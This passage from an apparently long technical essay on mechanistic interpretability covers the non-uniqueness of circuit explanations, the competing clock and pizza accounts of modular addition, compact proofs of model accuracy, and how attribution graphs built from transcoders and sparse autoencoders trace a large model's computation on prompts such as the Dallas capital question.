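Both strategies produced far too many answers to single out one explanation. One small XOR network contained 85 circuits that perfectly reproduced its behavior. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 perfectly fitting interpretations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The search that started from candidate algorithms found 159 perfect mappings into the network for just two algorithms. Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, so the totals aren't counts of distinct algorithms. But they included different algorithms that fitted the same network, as well as cases where the same algorithm fitted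 several parts of it.

As the networks grew, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The counts fell when a network had to learn several tasks, presumably because the tasks left fewer spare neurons. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar networks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider layers. Training methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

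These networks are much simpler than a language model, and XOR is an especially weak test. It has only four possible inputs, so there are only 16 possible truth tables, and a candidate that gave random answers would have a one in 16 chance of matching XOR. With eight binary inputs, the chance would be one in 2²⁵⁶. Realistic tasks therefore rule out far more candidates, but larger networks also offer far more, and nobody can list them all to find out whether more or fewer would fit. Méloux and colleagues tried a somewhat more realistic task, using a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and still found 3,209 circuits that passed. So the surplus isn't confined to logic puzzles, but different circuits can implement the same algorithm.

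### Accounts that predict and control

One response is that an account needn't be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This resembles constructive empiricism, the position in philosophy of science that a good theory must get observable results right but needn't correctly describe what can't be observed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies this position to features, which analysts could use for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. It also treats underdetermination, in which incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence, as a normal part of reasoning from limited evidence rather than a failure of method.

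Explanatory pluralists doubt that a network has a single correct breakdown into parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes the assumption of "One True Decomposition" and argues that understanding a network often requires several models of it that suit different aims. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* holds that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to make a crude change to a network needs less detail than someone who has to guarantee its performance.

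Pluralism is convincing when the accounts answer different questions. A description of Haiku's addition in terms of digits doesn't compete with one in terms of attention heads. But not-both and one-alone answer the same question at the same level of detail, and pluralism gives no reason to accept both for one set of neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position. It accepts that people may choose what to explain and what form an explanation can take. Once they have chosen, it treats which explanation fits best as a matter of fact, though there may be a tie.

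The paper's example shows why an account must do more than predict a network's answers. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1, so the output always equals X. An analyst can set B to zero, see that every answer is still right, and report that the network works through A. This account predicts every ordinary answer. But an engineer who relied on it to switch off the output would suppress A and see no change, because B would still equal X. Anyone who judges accounts by control therefore needs stricter tests than matching answers, because control depends on what happens under intervention.

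### Choosing the simplest account

Analysts could prefer the simplest account that fits, as scientists often do with theories, but they would have to decide what counts as simple. If "and", "or" and "not" each count as one step, not-both takes four steps and one-alone takes five. If "and not" counts as a single step, both take three. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for choosing between explanations of networks, lists how to measure simplicity properly as an open question.

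For circuits, size seems a more natural measure, but "smallest" has several meanings too. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits that fail if any single part is removed, circuits that fail if any group of parts is removed, and circuits with the fewest parts of any that work. The first two can differ because two parts may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing either one ruins the answer but removing both is harmless.

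Even the strongest version can leave a tie. In the example with two copies, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B are equally small. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them. Both circuits are also misleading because the full network uses A and B. A preference for small circuits rules out the circuit that includes both. Méloux and colleagues found that many incompatible circuits remained after they selected for accuracy and small size.

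There is also little reason to assume that the simplest account is true, since a network that computes an answer twice may predict as well as one that computes it once. It is sensible to test the simplest account first, but an analyst who chooses it over others that fit equally well is assuming something about the network that the evidence has not shown.

### Stricter causal tests

More interventions can sometimes distinguish accounts that fit equally well. If an experimenter forces A to 1 in the two-copy network, the output becomes 1 whatever the input. Under the account that contains only B, the output would still equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the account that contains only A in the same way, leaving only the account with both nodes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that when at least one candidate fits exactly, adding interventions either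 shrinks the set of candidates that fit exactly or leaves it unchanged.

That doesn't guarantee that only one account will remain, however. The 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions, and with unrestricted alignment maps such tests may not rule out any account. The right interventions are also obvious in the two-copy network, but in a large network, where a backup pathway may operate only on certain prompts, analysts don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate accounts.

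Wu and colleagues used a different kind of strict test on the networks that combine reorderings. They turned each account into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. A program can do this without any account by trying every input, so they judged each account by whether it gave a good guarantee with less computation. For networks that combined reorderings of five objects, their own account guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier accounts alone. This is a reason to prefer the newer account, though an incompatible account that nobody has thought of might do as well.

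Some other improvements make results more reliable without making them unique. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a discovered circuit stays the same when the dataset changes slightly. That would deal with noise, but a method could still return A every time and never return B. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the difference as "Validation is not identification." They examined ten papers that made causal claims about networks and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to single out one explanation. A further check of 30 papers by two people also found none.

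### Equivalent theories in physics

Physicists are comfortable with more than one formulation of the same theory. They can calculate a planet's orbit from forces or from a rule that selects one of all possible paths, and few worry about which is the real mechanism. People who analyze neural networks might try to take the same attitude when more than one account fits a network.

The comparison works only if the accounts are equivalent in the same way as the two formulations. Physicists can translate each formulation into the other, and both give the same predictions for every measurement of the orbit, even if something knocks the planet off course. Not-both and one-alone match only in their final output. Their intermediate values can't be translated into each other, and an experimenter who can read and change activations may be able to test for those values directly.

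Some disputes between analysts may still turn out to be like the one in physics. The matrix account and the coset account of the reordering networks looked contradictory until Wu and colleagues found that both described parts of the same structure. A translation of this kind would remove the conflict, but until someone finds one, analysts can't assume that two accounts are equivalent just because both pass.

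### Checking a model's own story

How much these responses help depends on what the account is for. Suppose a model that computes XOR receives the inputs 0 and 1 and outputs 1 with the explanation, "At least one input was on, and I checked that they weren't both on." The explanation is true if the network ran not-both, but false if it ran one-alone, because then the network never computed whether both inputs were on.

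Both accounts predict the same answers, so an analyst free to pick either could judge the model's explanation right or wrong at will. Choosing the simpler account doesn't solve this, since the verdict would then depend on whether "and not" counts as one step or two. Pluralism doesn't help either, because the model's explanation is about particular steps, which fixes the question and the level of detail. The argument from physics holds if the accounts are translations of each other, since a claim about the steps would then be true in both or false in both. Stricter causal tests are the most useful, because the model's explanation implies predictions about their results. If the network did check whether both inputs were on, changing the result of that check should change the output.

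Checking a model's explanation doesn't always require a unique account of the whole computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that when several accounts fit equally well, researchers report all of them instead of picking one. An analyst can then check whether they all agree about the model's specific claim. If they do, the analyst can judge the claim without knowing which account is right. Otherwise, the evidence isn't enough to tell whether the claim was true.

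Whether an expert's suggestion changed a model's answer is easy to check in this way, because any acceptable account has to match the model's answers with and without the suggestion. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is harder to check because it concerns a step inside the computation. The account that Lindsey and colleagues recovered has no carry, which counts against the claim. But showing that the claim is false would also require ruling out rival accounts that include a carry and fit Haiku's activations equally well.

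## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Researchers can run a small enough network on every possible input, whereas nobody can list everything a large model like Haiku might do. The task they have studied most in such networks is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 7, 5+4 is 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The networks learn a method quite different from the one most people would use, which is to add the numbers and subtract p if the total is p or more.

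### Adding with angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. They concluded that it works in four steps, which it carries out for several whole numbers k, called frequencies:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and the network stores this angle as its cosine and sine.
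2. The attention and MLP layers combine the angles of a and b, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output weights compare the combined angle with the angle of each candidate answer c by computing cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
4. The network adds up these values over its frequencies and picks the candidate with the highest total.

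The score for a candidate is therefore, apart from a weight on each frequency,

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

For example, when p = 7 and k = 1, neighboring numbers are about 51.4 degrees apart, so a = 5 is at 257.1 degrees and b = 4 is at 205.7. Their sum is 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The network doesn't have to subtract 7, because a full turn leads back to the same position. With the stored values, the first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

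| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer would still score highest, but only by 1 to 0.62. The other frequencies arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle, so a candidate close to the answer on one circle is far from it on another.

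There are three distinct frequencies when p is 7 and 56 when p is 113. Nanda's network used five of the 56. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a bound that helps explain why so few are enough. For p = 113, it implies that four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus of a million, 12 frequencies are enough for the same guarantee.

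Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their account. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each candidate answer for each pair of numbers, and the formula with five frequencies explains 95 percent of the variance in them. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions much worse. Removing everything else lowered its loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70 percent, so the parts of the scores that the account doesn't explain were mostly making the predictions worse.

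The account also helped explain grokking, a delayed improvement on examples outside the training data. The network trained on only 30 percent of the possible pairs and quickly memorized them, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around the 10,000th pass through the training data, when it rose sharply. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies and found that the algorithm had begun to form after about 1,400 passes. The sharp rise came later, while weight decay, which pushes weights to be smaller during training, was removing the memorized answers. Barez and colleagues describe later work that treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. That work predicted that a network could also lose its general solution, and experiments confirmed this.

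### Clocks and pizzas

Step 2 requires the network to multiply one number's cosine by the other's. Attention can do this because it multiplies what it reads by weights that also depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight. Both learned the task and placed numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used Nanda's method, which they called the clock, and that the other used a new method, which they called the pizza.

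The pizza method averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. Every other total has its own line through the center, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. This requires absolute values, which neurons can easily compute, instead of multiplication.

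The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the dial have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines meet. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the same as that of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. Scores in the pizza method therefore shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle:

score(c) = Σₖ |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

Analysts can use this to tell the two methods apart even when they give the same answers. Modulo 7, both 1+1 and 5+4 equal 2. With all three frequencies, the clock formula gives the right answer a score of 3 for both sums. The pizza formula gives it 3 for 1+1 but only 1.75 for 5+4, which is still well above the next-highest score of 0.22.

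Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the trained networks. They measured how much the right answer's score varied among pairs of numbers with the same difference, and divided this by the variation across all pairs. A low ratio means the score depends mostly on the difference between the numbers. The ratio was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33 percent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 percent, while the network with ordinary attention still got every answer right.

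They also compared how well each formula fitted the fixed-attention network's scores when it had only one circle. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 percent. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports, however, that when artificial scores were generated from either formula, the other still explained 81 percent of the variance. An analyst who tried only the clock formula on a pizza network could therefore have found a fairly good fit and accepted the wrong formula.

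Many networks may use neither method. In Zhong's main experiments, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that learned the task passed a strict test for whether their numbers lay on circles. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was 6 to 12 percent. Some of the others placed their numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless cites their paper as one of seven in which circles appear, and calls the circle a robust regularity.

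### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues think the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They looked at the first layer of neurons in both kinds of network, and in networks with no attention at all. Before a neuron sets negative values to zero, its value is usually close to a simple sum of two waves,

cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ),

where φ is a phase that differs between neurons. Such a neuron is active only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Because each frequency arranges the numbers differently, very few numbers belong to all the groups at once.

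They compare this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus like 113 has no such factors, so the network uses groups that only roughly resemble sets of numbers with equal remainders. McCracken and colleagues found that this account fitted networks with up to four layers, for both prime and composite moduli.

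At this level of detail, the account doesn't contradict Zhong's. McCracken and colleagues describe it as a template, and say clocks and pizzas can be different ways of carrying it out. But in a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers argue that even this difference isn't real. They downloaded Zhong's trained networks and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. If the clock network had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons should have traced out a circle. Instead they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and looked nearly identical to those of the pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the neurons' phases were also distributed almost the same way in both kinds.

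*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) shows how neurons can get from the disc to the answer. Nanda's account left this step unexplained: it described what came out of the MLP layer, but not how the neurons produced it. The new explanation is that the neurons perform numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up narrow strips. Each neuron acts as one strip. If there were a neuron for every phase φ, and each contributed to candidate c with weight cos(wc+2φ), their total would be

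∫ ReLU[cos(wa+φ) + cos(wb+φ)] cos(wc+2φ) dφ = (4/3) |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)),

where the integral runs over a full turn and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The right-hand side is the pizza formula, multiplied by a constant. No neuron has to multiply anything that depends on a by anything that depends on b.

This makes it hard to maintain that the clock network adds angles before its neurons do anything. But it doesn't quite show that the two networks work identically. If every neuron had exactly this form, the clock network's scores would depend on distance as much as the pizza network's do, but Zhong and colleagues measured the final scores and found much less dependence. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly compared what goes into the neurons. Ordinary attention may still do something that the shared account leaves out.

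All these analysts agree that the networks they analyzed in detail place numbers on circles at a few frequencies and choose the candidate answer where the waves coincide. They disagree about how the network combines the two inputs, which is a narrower disagreement than the names suggest. The same kind of step is in dispute when Haiku claims to have carried the 1.

### Matrices, cosets and five points

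Chughtai's and Stander's groups also disagree about how a network combines its inputs, in this case two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings, which make 14,400 pairs. Unlike in addition, the order of the two inputs matters.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) extends Nanda's account. A rotation can be written as a two-by-two matrix, and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Reorderings of five objects can also be written as matrices, for example four-by-four ones. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for reorderings a and b, then multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of the resulting matrix, which is largest for the right answer. For two-by-two rotations, this sum is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so modular addition is a special case. The formula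 explained between 95 and 98 percent of the variance in the scores for addition modulo 113, but only 59 percent in one of the networks for five objects.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) describes a process of elimination. For example, a neuron might test whether the combined reordering moves the first object to third place. If it does, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise, the neuron can become active and raise the scores of all the candidates that don't move the first object there. Once enough neurons have ruled out groups of candidates, only one candidate is left.

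Wu and colleagues found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai's doesn't explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander's covers when a neuron's inputs cancel, but not how large their sum is otherwise. If the inputs also nearly cancelled on many other pairs, the neuron would hardly help eliminate anything.

Stander and colleagues had tested their coset account with interventions, and the results were consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues performed the same interventions on a network that the account could not describe, and the results were again consistent with it. Passing these tests was therefore only weak evidence that an account was right, although they could have exposed a badly wrong one.

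Both groups had missed a set of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The four-by-four matrices shuffle these points just as the reorderings shuffle the five objects, and each neuron corresponds to a pair of points. This explains why Stander saw cosets, since all the reorderings that send a point to the same place give a neuron the same input. It also explains why Chughtai's networks learned one of the two sets of four-by-four matrices for these reorderings much more often than the other. The common set needs five points and therefore 5² = 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten points and 10² = 100 neurons.

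### Accounts as short proofs

Interventions had not settled the matter, so Wu and colleagues judged the accounts by the accuracy guarantees that could be proved from them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had introduced this method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. An account does well if its proof takes much less computation than running the network on every input and guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real one. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that compact proofs can be used to judge causal accounts regardless of how analysts found them.

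Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 transformers that each pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP neurons. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to.

There are almost 17 million possible sequences of four numbers. The first shortcut avoids checking them all by using the fact that attention produces a weighted average. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with 64³, or about 260,000, instead of 64⁴. Further shortcuts use more of the account, such as replacing the table of how strongly each number attends to each other number with a simple rule that depends only on size.

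| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also simplify attention and the path around it | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Same, with cheaper limits on the error | 28.3% | 2 million |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Further shortcuts weaken the guarantees quickly, although the networks haven't changed and are still almost always right. Some of the short proofs guaranteed practically nothing.

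The guarantees get worse because any simple account leaves small errors, and unless the analyst knows how they combine, the proof has to allow for all of them pushing toward a wrong answer. If a hundred errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum will typically be around 10, but the worst case is 100. Errors that pass through several matrices can grow much faster than this.

One pattern in the attention table is about 620 times stronger than the next, so that pattern alone approximates the whole table very accurately. But the table is the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors would combine, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could read of why such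 errors don't build up. One remedy they suggest is to settle for estimates of what typically happens instead of proofs, as ARC does.

A low guarantee can also result from a gap in the account. Among the 151 networks, those whose attention was closer to the simple pattern tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same kind. For Wu and colleagues' 100 networks, the coset account guaranteed 0 percent in every case. Their own account guaranteed an average of 50.4 percent, with guarantees near 100 percent for about half the networks and 0 percent for most of the rest. Many of the networks where it failed lacked part of the five-point structure. Among the 55 networks with no visible departure from that structure, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent.

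All 100 networks, including those that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain, had the patterns that Chughtai and Stander had described. So a pattern that appears in every network may still not explain how the networks work. But a failed proof doesn't refute an account, because analysts choose how to turn the account into a proof and may choose too pessimistically. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could have happened with the coset account.

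### How far the proofs reach

Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one simple task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate such proofs automatically using a crosscoder, which finds a single set of features for several layers at once. The researchers tried the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, and on models from the Pythia family. They got meaningful guarantees within single MLP layers but none for a whole model.

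Much of the error came from features that act on the same neuron, because the proof handles each feature separately. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied on average 30 percent of a neuron's total feature input. Penalizing the overlap during training raised this to 80 percent but made the crosscoder about 20 percent worse at reconstructing the activations. The penalty reduces one source of error, but the total is still too large for a useful guarantee about a complete model.

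Other work has made progress by proving narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers only inputs close to a given one. Its method works on the first layer of GPT-2, but its bounds become looser as networks get wider, and it has handled consecutive layers (up to four) only in an artificial transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver, a program that either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. The solver can check, for example, whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program for every input in a stated range. The paper doesn't aim to verify whole language models, and it suggests designing networks so that such claims are easier to check.

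### Why modular addition was readable

A small network can still be hard to understand. Nanda's network has about 225,000 weights. The networks in ARC's *AlgZoo* have between 8 and 1,408, yet ARC offers them as challenging test cases. One of the tasks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. In the talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) calls these networks "remarkably challenging to fully interpret".

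Part of the difference is that ARC has a stricter standard. It wants estimates of a network's loss from the weights to be at least as good as estimates from running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of compute. Nanda's 2023 account of modular addition would not have met this standard, because it didn't explain how the neurons produced their outputs.

The mathematics of modular addition also already existed. Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves, is a standard tool for anything that repeats. When Nanda and colleagues applied it to the network's weights, they found almost nothing outside a handful of frequencies. Chughtai likewise had an existing theory of how to write reorderings as matrices. There is no comparable theory for analysts of the second-largest-number networks, or for someone studying how a model judges the tone of a letter.

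Being able to run every input also helped. Nanda and colleagues could plot a neuron's response to all 12,769 pairs and see that it was periodic. Researchers can look for similar circular codes for numbers in a language model, but they can't check what those codes do on every prompt.

Even so, working out the algorithms took years. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis needed "significant amounts of manual effort", and several groups have since studied the same task. They found a second algorithm, an explanation of the neurons, and evidence that the two algorithms might be the same. Most of what they found was already present in the 2023 networks, and some of it came from files that Zhong and colleagues had published. *AlgZoo* suggests that fully understanding models with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become easy before anyone can fully understand models with billions.

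## Tracing the computation of large models

Lindsey and colleagues recovered Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 with a pipeline of several steps, each of which omits or assumes something. Another of their examples shows the steps more clearly. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could reach this same answer in two ways. It might work out, as a person would, that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or "Dallas" and "Austin" might have appeared together so often in training that the model links the two words directly.

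### Finding the features

To look for Texas in the activations, an analyst first has to undo superposition. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to copy a layer's activations by way of a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If x is the list of activations, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c,

where f lists how active each feature is, x̂ is the copy, and E, D, b and c are the SAE's own weights. Training adjusts these weights to minimize

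‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term measures how bad the copy is. The second penalizes active features, which pushes the SAE to describe each activation with only a few of them. Researchers then name each feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, so they would name a feature that responds to "Houston" and "the Lone Star State" "Texas". The whole set of features is called the SAE's dictionary.

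In 2024, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq complained that the usual way of reporting the quality of SAEs' copies of a model's activations hid how bad they were. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), replacing the real activations with an SAE's copy at a single layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires copies at many layers at once.

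An SAE also describes what is present at one point in the network without showing how the network computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can replace the layer's neurons. This makes the connections between features much simpler. In the original model, a feature in layer 5 affects one in layer 9 partly through thousands of neurons in between, each with its own threshold. With transcoders, the analyst can calculate a single number for the direct effect of one feature on the other.

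Ameisen and colleagues used a further variant, the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aₖ lists the active features at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ,

where each D is a table of learned weights. Several layers of a model may strengthen the same signal one after another. An ordinary transcoder needs a new "Texas" feature at each of these layers, while a cross-layer one can use a single feature for all of them, which keeps the final diagram small.

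### A copy with corrections

The replacement model is the original with the transcoder's features in place of all its MLP neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained replacements with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. The best replacement for the 18-layer model had the same top choice for the next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. The test was fairly hard, since they used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a 50 percent match makes the replacement a poor basis for claims about the original.

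They therefore corrected the copy separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they added back the exact difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections appear in the diagram as error nodes, which affect later features but are themselves unexplained. The researchers also froze the attention patterns, meaning how strongly each head reads from each position, at their values from the original run. They did the same for a rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream.

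The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would do this with any dictionary, even one whose features were useless, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. Ameisen and colleagues warn that matching outputs don't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism, and compare the copy to a formula that fits a curve well near one point and badly elsewhere.

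### The graph for Dallas

With attention frozen, analysts can split a feature's input into a sum of separate contributions. Each contribution, or edge, is

A = a × w,

where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the strength of its connection to the later one. Suppose a Texas feature has activity 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2. If a feature for capitals contributes 1.5 and an error node −0.5, the "Austin" feature receives 3 in total, and it becomes active if this is above its threshold. An attribution graph shows all such contributions, from the tokens of the prompt through the features and error nodes to the candidate answers.

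The full graph is too large to read because around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the answer, directly or through other nodes. With the usual settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behavior the graph explains by about 20 percent. This can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers trace the main paths in an interactive display and group similar features by hand. For example, they combine several features that respond to Texas in different contexts into one box labeled "Texas".

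For the Dallas prompt, this leaves a short diagram. The word "Dallas" activates the Texas group, and the word "capital" activates a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the two groups activate features that promote "Austin". A direct edge also runs from "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing Texas. The model therefore works out the state and also uses a shortcut, so both guesses about it were partly right.

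Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the original model, because the diagram describes only the copy. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento". Features for China produced "Beijing". This is good evidence that the model has something like a variable for the place whose capital it should name, and that later steps use whatever value the variable holds. A memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not produce "Sacramento". The swaps are weaker evidence of how much the shortcut contributes when nobody intervenes.

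### What the graphs leave out

The researchers report satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, including the Dallas prompt, so this example alone gives too favorable an impression.

Some of the failures come from attention. The graph shows that information about Texas moved from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but doesn't show why the attention heads read from "Dallas" and not from "Fact". In another example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model has to use it to avoid repeating the N. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly changes where heads attend.

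The graph can also contain edges that don't exist in the original model. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, but not necessarily to compute them in the same way. For example, if one layer of the original detects Texas and the next three layers each build on the result, a single cross-layer feature can write all four outputs at once. The graph is then simpler than the computation, and intervening on one of the middle layers may have an effect that an analyst wouldn't expect from the graph. In the researchers' own tests, interventions usually changed other features in the direction expected from the graph, with some deviations.

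### Dictionaries that disagree

All of this depends on the dictionary, and training it twice gives different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 features on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both dictionaries. The paper found the same pattern in three models and with several kinds of SAE, although SAEs trained with the older penalty described above shared more features than those of a popular newer type, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

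Changing the size of an SAE's dictionary also changes which features it contains. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) added features from large SAEs to smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the small dictionary was incomplete. Others could only replace features it already had. The researchers also trained a second SAE on the features of another SAE and found that many split into simpler parts, so the features in large dictionaries aren't basic units either. A feature for Einstein split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

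This matters less for the Dallas account, which only needs some set of features that represents Texas. It doesn't matter much whether one dictionary has a single Texas feature while another has separate ones for its cities and its politics, because grouping features by hand hides such differences. But grouping also hides the analyst's choices. In a less familiar computation, where nobody knows in advance which groups to look for, two analysts with different dictionaries could easily group the features differently. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features a model really uses.

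### Circuits of ordinary neurons

One way to avoid the problem is to do without a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, traces circuits through a model's own MLP neurons. The method scores each neuron's influence on a particular answer using gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if the neuron's activity changed slightly. It then keeps the highest-scoring neurons.

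A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's choice on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, where it has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is". In a second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, the researchers found small groups of neurons that carried out steps such as getting from the city to its state. Changing the activity of these groups changed the answer. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same intermediate step in Haiku, a different company's model, using a different method.

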